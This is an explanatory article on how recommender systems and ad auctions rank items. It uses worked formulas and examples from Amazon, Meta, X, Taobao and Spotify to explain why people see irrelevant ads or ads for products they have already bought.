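# Why recommender systems advertise irrelevant products, and what their errors show about their objectives

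## How does a system decide which product to show you?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a particular person. The items can be products in a shop, posts in a social media feed, films on a streaming service, or ads. No such system has direct access to what anyone wants. It works from records of what people have done, and several steps lie between the want and the item on the screen:

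want → behaviour → record → profile → prediction → score → item shown

Suppose a woman wants a camera for a holiday. She searches, opens four product pages, reads some reviews and buys a camera. The shop's computers record some of this behaviour, and each recorded view, click, purchase or message is a signal. Software uses these signals to build a profile of her, which can be a simple list of recent purchases or a few hundred hard-to-interpret numbers inside a neural network. A model uses the profile to make a prediction about a candidate item, such as a camera bag, usually the probability that she will click on it or buy it. A formula turns that prediction into a score, often combining it with other predictions and sometimes with amounts of money. The items with the highest scores appear on her screen.

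An error can occur at any of these steps. Perhaps she bought the camera for her father and has no interest in photography. The shop may have a record of her looking at the camera but no record of the purchase, because she bought it elsewhere. Her profile may still list cameras as an interest a year after the holiday. The model may put the probability of a purchase at 2% when the true figure is 0.2%. Even if all of this is right, the formula may give so much weight to an advertiser's payment that a product she is unlikely to want ranks first.

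To her, each of these is just an ad for something she doesn't want. But in the last case the system worked properly. It did well at its objective, the quantity its designers train or tune it to maximize, and that quantity was not her satisfaction.

A shop recommending its own stock, a feed ranking posts and an auction among advertisers all follow the same steps. They differ in who controls each step, which companies hold the data and which factors go into the scores.

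### A shop recommending its own stock

The shop is the simplest case because one company owns the catalogue, the purchase and browsing records, and the page where recommendations appear. It mostly lacks records of what its customers do in other shops.

The best-known method here is Amazon's item-to-item collaborative filtering. The filtering is "collaborative" because it predicts one customer's preferences from the behaviour of others. As Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm* tells it, earlier systems looked for customers who resembled the visitor and recommended what those customers had bought. The Amazon researchers Greg Linden, Brent Smith and Jeremy York compared products instead. Their procedure runs roughly like this:

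1. For each product A, collect the recent purchase histories of everyone who bought A, and count how many of them also bought each other product B.
2. Compare each count with the number that chance alone would produce, and keep a list of the products most related to A.
3. When a visitor arrives, look up the lists for the things that visitor bought recently.
4. Merge the lists. Products that turn up on several of them, and products with a strong relation to a past purchase, go to the top.

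Only a tiny share of customers buys any given product, so the counting is manageable. Amazon could rebuild the lists every day with early-2000s computers.

The comparison with chance matters a great deal. With raw counts, a few bestsellers would top every list, and Amazon Science gives Harry Potter books and trash bags as examples. Smith and Linden, in their 2017 retrospective *Two Decades of Recommender Systems at Amazon.com*, discuss a score that corrects for this:

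$$\text{relatedness} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\sqrt{\text{expected}}}$$

Here "observed" is the number of buyers of A who also bought B, and "expected" is the number who would have if the two purchases were unrelated.

If 1,000 people bought a certain camera, and 60 of them also bought a particular memory card when only 10 would have done so by chance, the card's score is (60 − 10)/√10, or about 15.8. Suppose 460 of the same people bought a bestselling novel that 400 would have bought anyway. The novel has far more buyers than the card and a larger excess over chance (60 people against 50), but its score is only (460 − 400)/√400 = 3, so the card correctly ranks well above it.

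Why the square root? Subtraction alone would favour the novel. Dividing by the full expected number would go wrong in the other direction, because a very obscure product with 0.01 expected buyers and a single actual one would score 99, against 5 for the memory card. With the square root the obscure product gets 9.9, which is still high for one person's coincidence but at least falls below the card. (The square root is also about the size of the random fluctuation in a count of this kind, so the score measures roughly how surprising the excess is.)

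Amazon calculated baselines like the 10 incorrectly for years. The method had been running for six years when Linden, Smith and York published it in 2003, and the company's researchers took several more to find the flaw. People who buy a lot are more likely than others to have bought the camera. Camera buyers therefore buy more, on average, than other customers, which makes them more likely to have bought almost any other product too. A baseline that uses the average customer is too low, so unrelated products look related.

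The fix was to count by purchase instead of by customer. If a fraction *p* of all purchases are of the memory card, then a camera buyer with *n* other purchases has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of having bought the card at least once. The expected number of card buyers is the sum of these chances over all camera buyers. If the card makes up one purchase in a thousand and each of the 1,000 camera buyers made 10 other purchases, the expected number is almost exactly 10, as above. If each made 50, it is about 49, and the 60 observed sales give a score of 1.6 instead of 15.8, so the apparent connection between camera and card nearly vanishes. Smith said the correction greatly improved the quality of the recommendations. The error had nothing to do with anyone's motives, since the shop gained nothing from recommending unrelated products.

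Even with the right baseline, a high score means only that people who buy A buy B unusually often. The calculation uses no information about why. Amazon's researchers have since added other factors, including brand preferences, the timing of recommendations and ways to distinguish between people who share an account.

### A feed ranking posts

In a feed, other users and publishers supply the items, and the platform holds nearly all the data about who looked at what. Most of that data is engagement, which means recorded interaction with an item, such as clicks, likes, comments and viewing time.

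Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, explains how Facebook chooses and orders posts. The software gathers the available posts from a person's friends, groups and followed Pages, and a lightweight model cuts these down to about 500. Further models then predict how the person will behave towards each post, including the chance that they will scroll past it or open the list of people who liked it. These predictions use signals such as the number of seconds the person spent on status updates in the past 14 days and how often in the past week they scrolled quickly past posts by the same friend. The system then sorts the posts by a relevance score. Ads and suggested posts appear in the same feed but come from separate systems.

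A dozen predictions do not yet make an order. Something has to combine them into one number, and the usual choice is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w_1 P(\text{action}_1) + w_2 P(\text{action}_2) + \dots$$

Each *P* is the predicted probability of an action, and each *w* is that action's weight, which employees choose at most companies. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) cites leaked TikTok documents that contain a formula of this form, which combines likes, comments, plays and expected playing time.

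The social network X has published the most detail about how it ranks posts. According to the description it released with its code in May 2026, a model predicts how likely a person is to take each of 15 actions on a post. These include liking, replying, sharing and following the author, as well as blocking, muting and reporting, which carry negative weights. The model bases its predictions on the person's past engagement, and X reports that it has removed every hand-written feature for judging relevance. In practice, a post counts as relevant if it is likely to draw reactions that raise its score.

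In August 2026, X also published the working weights. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the same code, gives a like a weight of 0.5 and each second of viewing a weight of 0.004, so a copied link would have a weight of 20.

An example with invented probabilities shows how these weights affect the ranking. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like, a 0.1% chance of a copied link and an expected viewing time of 5 seconds. Its score on these three terms is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.09. A stranger's heated argument has a 2% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a copied link and an expected viewing time of 20 seconds, so it scores 0.01 + 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.29. The argument ranks above the photo, although the person is five times as likely to like the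 photo. The real score has many more terms, and X adjusts it afterwards, for instance to keep one author from filling the feed. Even so, changing the weights can reorder the whole feed without changing any prediction about the person.

### An auction among advertisers

Ads involve another party, the advertiser, which has its own money and data. The advertiser pays a platform to bring about an action called a conversion, usually a purchase but sometimes an app installation or a sign-up. Each time a space opens on someone's screen, the platform decides which advertiser gets it.

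A shop that advertises has its own sales records and a log of visitors to its website, while the platform has the person's activity on its own services, plus whatever advertisers and other partners pass on. Instagram says advertisers can choose an audience by age, location or interests, or can supply a list of email addresses or website visitors. Lists of visitors allow retargeting, which means showing people ads for products or shops they have already looked at. The woman who opened four camera pages may see those cameras again on Instagram because the shop has asked the platform to reach its recent visitors. Advertisers get much less information back, since Instagram does not give them information that personally identifies someone without that person's permission. Both companies can therefore easily lack a complete record of a purchase.

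Once an ad has a person in its audience, it enters an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta uses on its platforms:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that the person will do what the advertiser is paying for. The quality term includes how often people hide the ad and whether it uses sensational language, among other things. The ad with the highest total wins. In most campaigns, the advertiser only sets a budget and Meta's software chooses the bids. Imana and colleagues point out that in these campaigns Meta's models control all three numbers, and the advertiser sees none of them.

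Suppose a luggage company will pay $40 for a sale, and the woman with the camera has a 0.1% chance of buying a suitcase. Showing her that ad is worth 4 cents. A maker of camera bags will pay $5, and she has a 0.5% chance of buying a bag, so that ad is worth 2.5 cents. The suitcase ad ranks higher, even though she is five times more likely to buy the bag. If the quality term is in the same units, it reverses the result only if the bag ad's quality score is more than 1.5 cents higher.

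The advertiser chooses which action goes into the formula. According to Meta's *Bidding overview* for developers, the platform combines the bid with the probability of the goal the advertiser selected. The same ad for a camera bag can therefore reach different people depending on whether the advertiser chose clicks or sales.

Google does not publish a single equation for its search auction, but its *About Ad Rank* lists six factors, including the bid, the quality of the ad and of the page behind it, the context of the search, and minimum thresholds. Without the thresholds, some ad would always win, however poor the candidates. In Google's example, seven ads have scores of 80, 50, 30, 10, −10, −30 and −35. With a minimum of 0, the last three do not appear, and with a minimum of 40 for the places above the search results, only the first two qualify for those places. On other websites, Google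 ranks ads by bids, campaign goals and quality, according to its *About the Display Network ad auction*, and advertisers can choose to pay only when a conversion follows.

The probability of a conversion is hard to estimate, because conversions are rare. The standard approach splits it in two:

$$P(\text{conversion}) = P(\text{click}) \times P(\text{conversion} \mid \text{click})$$

With a 2% chance of a click and a 5% chance that a click leads to a sale, the result is 0.1%. (Platforms may also count sales without a click. At Pinterest, as *Multi-Faceted Large Embedding Tables for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025) sets out, the auction also uses the probability that someone converts after merely seeing an ad.)

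Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCO*, found a fault in this step at Meta that didn't show up in average results. Meta's models treated every interaction with an ad as the same kind of click, whether the person tapped the button leading to the shop or just liked the ad. Taps on the button led to conversions at nearly four times the rate of likes and comments. Suppose button taps convert at 4%, likes convert at 1%, and the two are equally common. A model with one conversion rate for all clicks will predict 2.5%. That average is correct, so standard monitoring detects no error. But the model scores an ad that gets mostly likes up to two and a half times too high, and that ad takes space from others that would have sold more. When Shen and colleagues gave the model separate estimates for the two kinds of click, conversions per click rose by 2.8%.

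Meta had good reason to fix that error, since it cost advertisers sales. Its announcements show that it tracks conversions and clicks. When it introduced a new ad-ranking model on Instagram, it reported 3% more conversions and a 5% higher click-through rate (the share of ad views that lead to a click) among the users it targeted (Meta, 2026).

Many shops now sell advertising space among their own recommendations, so a shop's list can also be partly an auction. *UGR* (2026) describes an e-commerce system that ranks ads and ordinary products in a single list. Every item has a recommendation score, and only ads get an additional amount, proportional to the predicted click rate times the advertiser's bid.

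### Implicit feedback

All of these systems learn mainly from implicit feedback, meaning what people do for reasons other than giving feedback. Explicit feedback, such as a star rating or a tap on "not interested", is a more direct measure of what someone thinks, but there is much less of it. Milli and colleagues note that this scarcity led Netflix to rely more and more on what people watched and less on how they rated it.

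Implicit feedback has no proper way to record a "no". Amazon Science describes the data for Prime Video, Amazon's film service, as a huge grid with a row for each customer and a column for each film. A cell contains a one if the customer has watched the film and is blank otherwise. A blank can mean that the customer would hate the film, has never heard of it, saw it in the cinema, or is going to watch it tonight. A shop's sales records have the same gap, because the shop can count a purchase as a yes but can't tell why a customer didn't buy something.

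Designers can even put the ambiguity to use. Amazon's researchers trained a neural network to reproduce the grid after squeezing each customer's row through a layer of only 100 units, far too few to copy it exactly. The network therefore made mistakes, and filled some blank cells with a high probability that the customer had watched the film. Those confident mistakes became the recommendations. (The first version did worse than a plain list of bestsellers, until the team took the order of viewing into account.)

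Blanks also depend on what the system has shown before. Nobody can click on a product they were never shown, so a model that treats every blank as a refusal will keep ranking unseen products low. *UGR* points out that past displays also reflect advertisers' bids as well as shoppers' preferences. If a model learns what people like from those displays, an ad that was shown widely because of a high bid gets a higher recommendation score. The formula then adds the current bid, so the advertiser's money counts twice, once as if it were the shopper's taste.

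A recorded "yes" is also limited evidence of what someone wants. A one in the Prime Video grid means only that somebody using the account watched the film. It does not show who watched it or whether they enjoyed it. When the woman buys her camera, the shop gains its strongest evidence yet that she is interested in cameras, but she no longer needs one.

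## Why do you see ads for things you have already bought?

In April 2018 the British writer Jac Rayner complained on Twitter that Amazon was emailing her about toilet seats after she had already bought one. She wrote that she had bought it out of "necessity, not desire," that she did not collect toilet seats, and that she was not going to treat herself to another. The tweet drew over 404,000 likes, according to Lucidworks' *How Amazon Can Fix Its Recommendations*.

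Many people have had the same experience elsewhere on the web. The Billfold's *Why Does the Internet Try to Sell You a Wedding Dress* (2017) recounts how Chaia Milstein bought a wedding dress from the online shop ModCloth and saw ads for wedding dresses almost immediately.

The two cases probably have different causes. Amazon sold Rayner the seat, so it had a record of the purchase, but the software behind its emails either did not use that record or used it badly. The companies that placed the wedding-dress ads may have had a record of Milstein's browsing but not of her purchase. Either way, the ad is based on a stale signal, meaning one that was accurate when it was recorded but no longer describes what the person wants.

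### When the record of the purchase is missing

Only about two in every 100 visitors to a retailer's website buy something, according to MIT Technology Review (2011), and retargeting is an attempt to win back some of the other 98. For the woman with the camera, it works roughly like this:

1. She opens a camera's product page. A small piece of code on the page, which the trade calls a pixel, puts a cookie (a file with an identifying number) in her browser and reports the visit to an ad platform such as Meta or Google. Shopify, which sells software to online shops, says that a pixel can also report what she puts in her basket and what she buys.
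2. The shop asks the platform to reach everyone who viewed the camera in the past 30 days and did not buy it.
3. She opens a news site. An ad company recognizes the cookie and enters the shop's ad in the auction for the space on her screen.
4. She buys the camera.
5. Someone has to take her off the list.

The last step is easy if she buys from the same shop in the same browser. The shop can remove her with a second piece of code on its thank-you page. PYMNTS's *When The Path To Purchase Follows Consumers Home* calls this code a burn pixel. The shop can also give the platform an exclusion list of customers who should not get the ad.

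But she may buy the camera in a physical shop, where only the till records the sale, or on her phone, where ad companies may take her for a different person. If she buys it from a rival, the first shop has no way to find out. Suppose 1,000 people view the camera at the first shop, 20 buy it there, and 60 buy a camera somewhere else. A perfect exclusion list removes only the 20, so the other 60, three-quarters of the new owners, keep seeing the ads.

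Even when you buy from the shop's own website, the advertiser may not find out. Half a dozen companies may handle a single ad, and Digital Trends' *Why do you see ads for stuff you’ve already bought?* describes shops whose software records the sale but does not pass it on. An executive at the ad marketplace Sonobi told the site that fixing this would take so much cooperation that it isn't worth the effort. PYMNTS thinks the fix is fairly easy, but it is describing a smaller job, since one shop can add code to its own thank-you page in an afternoon. The Sonobi executive is describing the harder job of getting rival shops, ad networks and data firms to share their sales records.

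When companies do share records, they have to match one firm's identification numbers with another's. In AdExchanger's *There’s A Reason Online Advertising Is Still Haunted By Bad Retargeting*, an executive at the ad-technology firm Sizmek put the usual match rate at about 60%. His company sold a remedy, so the figure is only a rough guide. Failed matches do the most harm on exclusion lists, because buyers the platform cannot match keep seeing the ads, whereas an unmatched person on a list of people to reach just gets no ad. At a 60% match rate, 40 of every 100 buyers on an exclusion list would keep seeing the ads.

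How long the shop keeps people on its advertising list also matters. If it keeps them for 30 days and the woman buys elsewhere on day 6, she will see camera ads for another 24 days. A seven-day list would prevent nearly all of those ads, but it would also drop customers who take three weeks to decide. If she returns to the product page to check which batteries the camera takes, the pixel records a new visit and the 30 days can start again.

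In a survey of 3,000 US electronics buyers between May and July 2015, more than 52% of ad impressions (showings of an ad) came after the purchase, PYMNTS reports. For cameras, the share was 64%. The media company Purch, which had an interest in the result, paid for the survey and worked on it with the measurement firm comScore. The survey is old, but it is the only one with a figure for how common these ads are.

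The 52% is less damning than it sounds, because about half of the ads would have come after the purchase even if they had nothing to do with it, assuming the study covered equal periods before and after. PYMNTS also describes them as ads for electronics, so some were presumably for headphones or phone cases. The ads fell from roughly 2% of impressions a day in the first week after the purchase to about 1.1% a day over days 8 to 30. PYMNTS emphasizes that the later period had the largest share of any period, 26% compared with about 16% in the first week, but it is 23 days long. The buyers kept searching for about a month after they bought, perhaps to reassure themselves that they had chosen well, and each search gave the ad companies a new signal.

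A button marked "I already bought this" would let you tell retargeting firms about your purchase. Executives at three ad-technology firms told Digiday's *Internet mysteries* that the technology exists. However, each retargeting firm has its own system, so a click on one firm's button would not reach the others. Google lets people mark an ad as unwanted, but it told Digital Trends that advertisers decide how to interpret that feedback.

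### Fresh data or complete data

Late records also affect the models that predict purchases, because these models learn from the results of earlier ads. Suppose a platform shows the woman a camera ad on Monday, and she has bought nothing by Tuesday. The model could count the ad as a failure, but she may well buy a camera on Friday.

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, found that a conversion can come as much as a month after the ad. His solution was a second model that predicts the delay. In its simplest form, let *p* be the probability that a person ever converts and *m* the average delay in days among those who do. If someone has not converted *a* days after the ad, the chance that they still will is

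$$\frac{p\,e^{-a/m}}{1 - p + p\,e^{-a/m}}$$

With a 5% chance of a conversion and an average delay of 5 days, the chance that a purchase is still to come is 4.1% after one day without one and 0.1% after 20. One day without a purchase is therefore very weak evidence that the user won't buy, but after 20 days the model can safely count the case as a "no" in training.

Without such a correction, a company has two poor options. It can count everyone who hasn't bought yet as a "no", but Ktena and Huszár (2019), working at Twitter, warn in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* that a model trained this way tends to underestimate how many people will respond. Or the company can wait until all the results are in, and then its model is out of date. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) describes this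 as a trade-off between a fresh model and correct data. The wait can be long because each advertiser on Google sets the period after a click in which a purchase counts, from 2 hours to 90 days, according to Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021) in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*.

*Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off between waiting for complete sales figures and learning from early ones. It uses data from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, on purchases made within seven days of a click on an ad. Only 40% of the final sales value came immediately, and the share passed 60% after a day. A model that learned from every purchase as it happened did better on a ranking measure than one that waited the full seven days, scoring 0.8165 against 0.8055,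 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But its predictions of the amount spent fell within 20% of the truth slightly less often (25.0% of the time against 25.6%). The paper's own system learns from early figures, adds an estimate of the sales still to come, and corrects itself after seven days. It beat both models on both measures, with 0.8235 and 26.1%.

Until the record of a purchase reaches the recommender system, a shopper who bought a camera an hour ago looks the same in its data as one who is still deciding, so the system has no basis for treating them differently.

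### When the model leaves out need

None of this explains the toilet seats, because Amazon had a record of the purchase. Smith and Linden write that Amazon's item-to-item method filters out products the customer has already bought. The filter works on individual products, so it would stop Amazon from recommending the same seat to Rayner again, but not the oak one or the one that closes softly, which she hadn't bought.

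The relatedness score can then push the oak seat to the top. Suppose 10,000 people bought Rayner's seat. By chance, one of them would also have bought the oak seat, but in fact 16 did, some for a second bathroom and some because the first seat didn't fit. The score is (16 − 1)/√1 = 15, nearly as high as the 15.8 for the camera and the memory card. Yet 60 of the 1,000 camera buyers bought the card, which is 6%, while only 0.16% of the seat buyers bought the second seat. A few extra sales of a second toilet seat are enough for a high score, because chance alone would produce almost none. (Whether Rayner's emails arose in exactly this way is not public, but the method allows it.)

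Smith and Linden wrote about the importance of time the year before her tweet. In their examples, buying a stapler is weak evidence of what else the buyer might like. A dishwasher repair kit stops being relevant once the dishwasher works again, whereas a sailing manual can point to an interest that lasts for years. A baby rattle also stays informative, because a few years later the same family will be shopping for an older child. A rule that gives all old purchases less weight would suit the repair kit but give the sailing manual too little weight. For the rattle, it would reduce the ads for baby toys without replacing them with ads for products that suit an older child.

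The order of purchases also matters. Quadrana, Cremonesi and Jannach (2018), in *Sequence-Aware Recommender Systems*, point out that an accessory can be worth recommending only after the person has bought the main product. A new camera owner may want a memory card, but most people who buy a memory card already have a camera.

Yi, Hsieh and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Demand-Aware Recommendation*, turned the idea of need into a formula. They estimate a person's intention to buy an item as

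$$\text{intention} = x - \max(0,\; d - t)$$

Here *x* is how much the person likes the item, *t* is the time since they last bought anything in the same category, and *d* is the inter-purchase duration, the usual time between purchases in that category. If *t* is shorter than *d*, the difference lowers the intention. Once *t* reaches *d*, there is no penalty and the intention depends only on *x*. The system recommends items whose intention is above a threshold.

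Take a television with a liking of 10 and an inter-purchase duration of 60 months, and a toothpaste with a liking of 2 and a duration of one month. (These numbers are invented.)

| Months since last purchase in the category | Intention: television | Intention: toothpaste |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −49.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | −49 | 2 |
| 52 | 2 | 2 |
| 60 or more | 10 | 2 |

With a threshold of 1, the toothpaste qualifies almost immediately and the television only after 51 months. A higher liking shortens the wait, so an enthusiast with a liking of 30 would start to see televisions after 31 months. Because *t* runs from the last purchase of any television, the penalty applies to every model in the shop, and the same rule would have covered the oak toilet seat.

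It can't make up for missing records, though. If someone has never bought anything in a category, Yi and colleagues set *t* to infinity, so there is no penalty. There is also no penalty for someone who bought a television from another shop yesterday, because that purchase isn't in the records.

Most other recommendation methods would struggle to learn these patterns from the data without a special formula, because they assume a small number of tastes can explain everyone's choices. Yi and colleagues made up an example with 50 people and 100 durable goods, in which 10 underlying tastes accounted for everything the people liked. After subtracting the time penalties, they needed 50 separate patterns to describe what the same people intended to buy, the most possible with 50 people. Tastes alone can't predict whether you need a television this month, because that depends on when you bought the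 last one.

The model estimates the durations from purchase records. If many people buy two items in a category within a week, for instance, the model lowers its estimate for that category, because a long duration would imply that they bought things they had little intention of buying. For a sample of 300 Amazon customers, the estimates were 326 days for automotive products, 271 for patio and garden, 158 for digital music, 94 for office products, 40 for pet supplies and 38 for musical instruments. The estimate was zero for baby products, beauty, groceries, streamed video and Android apps.

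Only some of these durations are plausible. Few people wait five months between song purchases, and musical instruments, which Yi and colleagues class as durable, have a shorter duration than pet supplies. One likely reason is that the dates come from customers' reviews, and people may review a purchase months later or several at a time. The categories are also broad, so "automotive" can cover both car batteries and air fresheners. On the full set of 72 million reviews, some durations were much shorter. The method's estimate tends to be close to the shortest gap in a category, so a few people who review two lawnmowers in one week can make it too short for the whole category.

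Yi and colleagues also tested the full model on purchases that they had held back. The model ranked each of these purchases among a sample of other products, placing it 16.7% of the way down the list on average, where a random order would average 50%. Weighted matrix factorization, a standard method that allows for the ambiguity of blank cells, averaged 27.3%, and probabilistic matrix factorization, which does not, averaged 38.4%.

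That is a large improvement, but it is hard to say how much of it came from timing. If the durations were too short, the time penalty can't have contributed much, and Yi and colleagues take the result as evidence for the way their model handles blanks. The test was also easier than real life. They held back a random tenth of each person's purchases, so the model could learn from purchases made after the ones it had to predict. *Are We Solving a Well-Defined Problem?* (Sun, 2025) criticizes such random splits and traces them to the standard definition of the recommendation task, which includes people, items and past behaviour but no dates.

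### Predicting the second purchase

If a shop filters out everything you have bought before, it also filters out things you need to buy again, such as toothpaste when you are about to run out.

In January 2014, researchers at Amazon looked at popular shopping sites and found none that recommended things from a customer's own purchase history. *Buy It Again* (Bhagat, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2018) describes the system they built to do this. They first considered ranking products by how often the customer had bought them, but that would keep nappies at the top after the child had outgrown them. If the score fades with time, it is highest immediately after the purchase, when the customer needs the product least.

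They predict separately whether a customer will buy a product again and when. For the first prediction, they divide the number of customers who bought the product more than once by the number who bought it at least once. If 6,000 of 10,000 people who bought a pack of nappies bought it again, the result is 60%, whereas if only 30 of 10,000 bought the same toilet seat again, it is 0.3%. They exclude products below a cut-off from the repeat recommendations.

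For the timing, one of their models combines the customer's own habits with those of other people:

$$\text{purchases per day} = \frac{k + \alpha}{t + \beta}$$

In this formula, *k* is the number of times the customer has bought the product and *t* is the number of days since the first purchase. The values of α and β come from other customers. With α = 2 and β = 60, the typical customer buys the product every 30 days. Someone who has bought it four times in 60 days, or every 15 days, gets an estimated rate of 6/120, or once every 20 days. As this customer's history grows, the estimate moves closer to their own rate.

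If the rate is constant, a customer is still as likely to buy a product again the day after buying it as on any other day. Bhagat and colleagues therefore modified the model to account for the time since the last purchase. Their work raised the click-through rate on Amazon's personalized recommendations page by more than 7%.

There are few public figures on how often people buy things again. *Portrait of an Online Shopper* (2015) gives median gaps between purchases of 30 and 31 days for packs of 162 and 152 nappies, 42 days for a pack of 448, and 62 days for bath tissue. The largest pack holds nearly three times as many nappies as the smaller ones, but the gap before the next order is only about 40% longer. The paper suggests that automatic orders may explain why so many gaps are close to one or two months. If so, a model trained on these gaps is partly learning the delivery schedules people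 chose, rather than just how fast they use things up.

The US retailer Target takes account of categories too. *Personalized Category Frequency prediction for Buy It Again recommendations* (Pande, Ghosh and Park, 2023) describes a system that works out which categories a customer is likely to buy from again, then picks products within them. *Elevating Guest Repurchasing Behavior Using Buy It Again Recommendations* (Chennu, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) presents the system's successor, which uses a Hawkes process, a formula in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. In this model, a purchase's effect on later purchases is the sum of two curves, one that starts high and then falls, which suits strawberries, and one that peaks weeks later, which suits shampoo. In two-week trials with randomly chosen customers, the new model increased the click-through rate by more than 30%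 and revenue by about 30% over the old one.

The first of Target's curves peaks just after the purchase, a shape that Bhagat and colleagues had dismissed as counter-intuitive. Their reasoning was sound for a bottle of shampoo, but it was an intuition about shoppers in general. Target's model can fit the relative weights of the curves to shoppers' actual behavior.

Taobao now takes the possibility of a second purchase into account when it ranks ads. The system that Li and colleagues tested in 2026 predicts whether a click will lead to one purchase or several, and uses a different part of its network for each case. In the bidding they describe, an ad's score depends on the expected sales value of a click, so a predicted second purchase raises the score.

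These repeat-purchase models might not have spared Rayner her emails. Sun proposes treating repeat purchases and discoveries as separate tasks, where the candidates for a repeat purchase are the products a person has already bought and the candidates for a discovery are all the others. Rayner's own seat would be a repeat-purchase candidate, which Amazon's cut-off would probably remove. The oak seat would be a discovery candidate because it's new to her. A shop could therefore time its toothpaste recommendations very well and still offer her another toilet seat, unless its discovery model also took account of the category she had just bought from.

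### Is a recent buyer still a good prospect?

Showing a toilet-seat ad to someone who has just bought a toilet seat can be reasonable, because that person may still be more likely than a stranger to buy one. The first seat might not fit, or they may have another bathroom. The purchase is also evidence that they buy toilet seats, which the advertiser may not have for a stranger.

An example shows how strong that last reason can be. Suppose a town has 100,000 adults, of whom 100 are landlords who each buy a toilet seat every month, and everyone else buys one every eight years. In an average month the landlords buy 100 seats and the others buy about 1,040, so landlords make up 8.8% of the month's buyers. All of them will buy again next month, while an adult picked at random has a 1.1% chance of buying. A recent buyer is therefore nearly eight times as likely to buy a seat next month as a random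 adult, even though 91% of recent buyers don't need another.

Without the landlords, the comparison reverses, because recent buyers now have no chance of buying next month and strangers have about a 1% chance. But if two in every 100 recent buyers have to replace a seat that didn't fit, recent buyers are again more likely to buy than strangers, and the defence holds. These ads are easier to defend for things people rarely buy, because strangers rarely buy them either. Ads for toothpaste are much harder to defend. If people buy a tube every four weeks, about a quarter of strangers will buy one in the coming week, but hardly anyone who bought one yesterday will.

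The argument gets weaker over time. In the imaginary town, anyone who hasn't bought a second seat after a month is not a landlord and won't need one for years. People replacing seats that don't fit will mostly do so early too. Two weeks of toilet-seat emails might be a reasonable gamble, but by the third month the shop has good evidence that the customer won't buy another seat soon. The shop could also have checked how many seats each customer had bought before. Applying the formula from Amazon's repeat-purchase model to toilet seats as a category would separate most landlords from everyone else.

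A company that sells only toilet seats has to choose which people to advertise to, so it makes sense for it to compare recent buyers with strangers. But Amazon was choosing which products to put in an email to one person. If Rayner had a 2% chance of buying another seat and a 5% chance of buying a bath mat at the same profit, Amazon should have advertised the bath mat, no matter how unlikely a stranger was to want a seat.

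There is little public evidence for or against the defence. In the Taobao data, 53.55% of the ad clicks that led to a purchase led to more than one within seven days, but Li and colleagues do not say that people bought the same kind of thing twice, and their sample deliberately includes more of the site's most active users. Bhagat and colleagues found repeat purchases of HDMI cables and memory cards, which a shop might easily have assumed people buy only once. In *Portrait of an Online Shopper*, people who bought the DVD of *Frozen* more than once bought it again after a median of 12 days, perhaps to give copies away.

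These cases show that quick second purchases happen. To test the defence, a shop would have to compare recent buyers of toilet seats, for example, with similar people who had not bought one, and withhold the ads from some people in each group. Withholding ads matters because some buyers, such as landlords, would buy another seat anyway. None of the ad-technology firms that replied to Digiday knew of a simpler trial, in which people could opt out of ads for things they had already bought.

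## Whose behaviour is the system reading?

An up-to-date signal can still mislead. A woman who buys a camera for her father makes the same searches, reads the same reviews and pays the same price as someone buying one for herself. If the shop then recommends lenses to her, its recommender system is using a misattributed signal, which is one it links to the wrong person or the wrong motive.

### Several people on one account

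For years, Spotify treated everything an account played as evidence of its owner's taste. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023), written by one of its engineers, explains that this failed when people played music for a purpose such as sleep or exercise, played it for somebody else, or shared an account. Sleep music made up more than 30% of the engineer's own listening, so a weekly list of new recommendations filled up with soft piano, although the engineer preferred dance music, funk and West African tracks during the day.

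Children cause the best-known version of the problem. Every year Spotify gives listeners a summary of their most-played music, called Wrapped, and Motherly's *Spotify Wrapped proves kids are taking over their parents’ Spotify accounts* describes a mother who announced that her 2023 summary really belonged to four-year-old Emily. (Emily's top artist was AC/DC.)

Small children can take over a profile because they like repetition. Suppose a father plays 60 different songs a week, once each, and his daughter asks for the same cartoon theme ten times a day. The theme then accounts for 70 of the account's 130 weekly plays, or 54%. If the system counts plays, the theme ranks as his favourite by a huge margin. If it counts different songs, the theme is only one of 61, but the system also ignores adults' replays of songs they love.

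Spotify found that millions of its users played music for sleep, work, children and the like, and that they used its recommendations less than other users did. Bad recommendations may have discouraged them. But someone who mostly plays white noise at night may also have little use for new music.

### The wrong reason

Even when an account has only one user, the system may have no record of why that user did something. In November 2002, the Wall Street Journal ran a story about owners of TiVo, a digital video recorder that taped extra programmes based on what its owner had already recorded. The forum user vniow reposted the text in *what to do when your tivo thinks youre a pregnant gay man*. One owner, the film-maker Mike Binder, had set his TiVo to tape a film because he had made it. The film was about a man whose wife becomes bisexual, and the TiVo then began taping a steady stream of gay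 programming.

The title comes from Ray Everett-Church, a gay privacy consultant who had ordered the series *Queer as Folk* from Amazon and then bought a baby book for a pregnant friend. Amazon recommended parenting books to him for weeks.

Some owners tried to correct their recorders' suggestions and made them worse. Basil Iwanyk, a film executive, kept getting programmes with gay themes, so he recorded war films solely to change the suggestions. The recorder then started taping documentaries about Joseph Goebbels and Adolf Eichmann. The software had no way to distinguish his attempt at correction from an interest in war, so it wrongly attributed the recordings to his taste.

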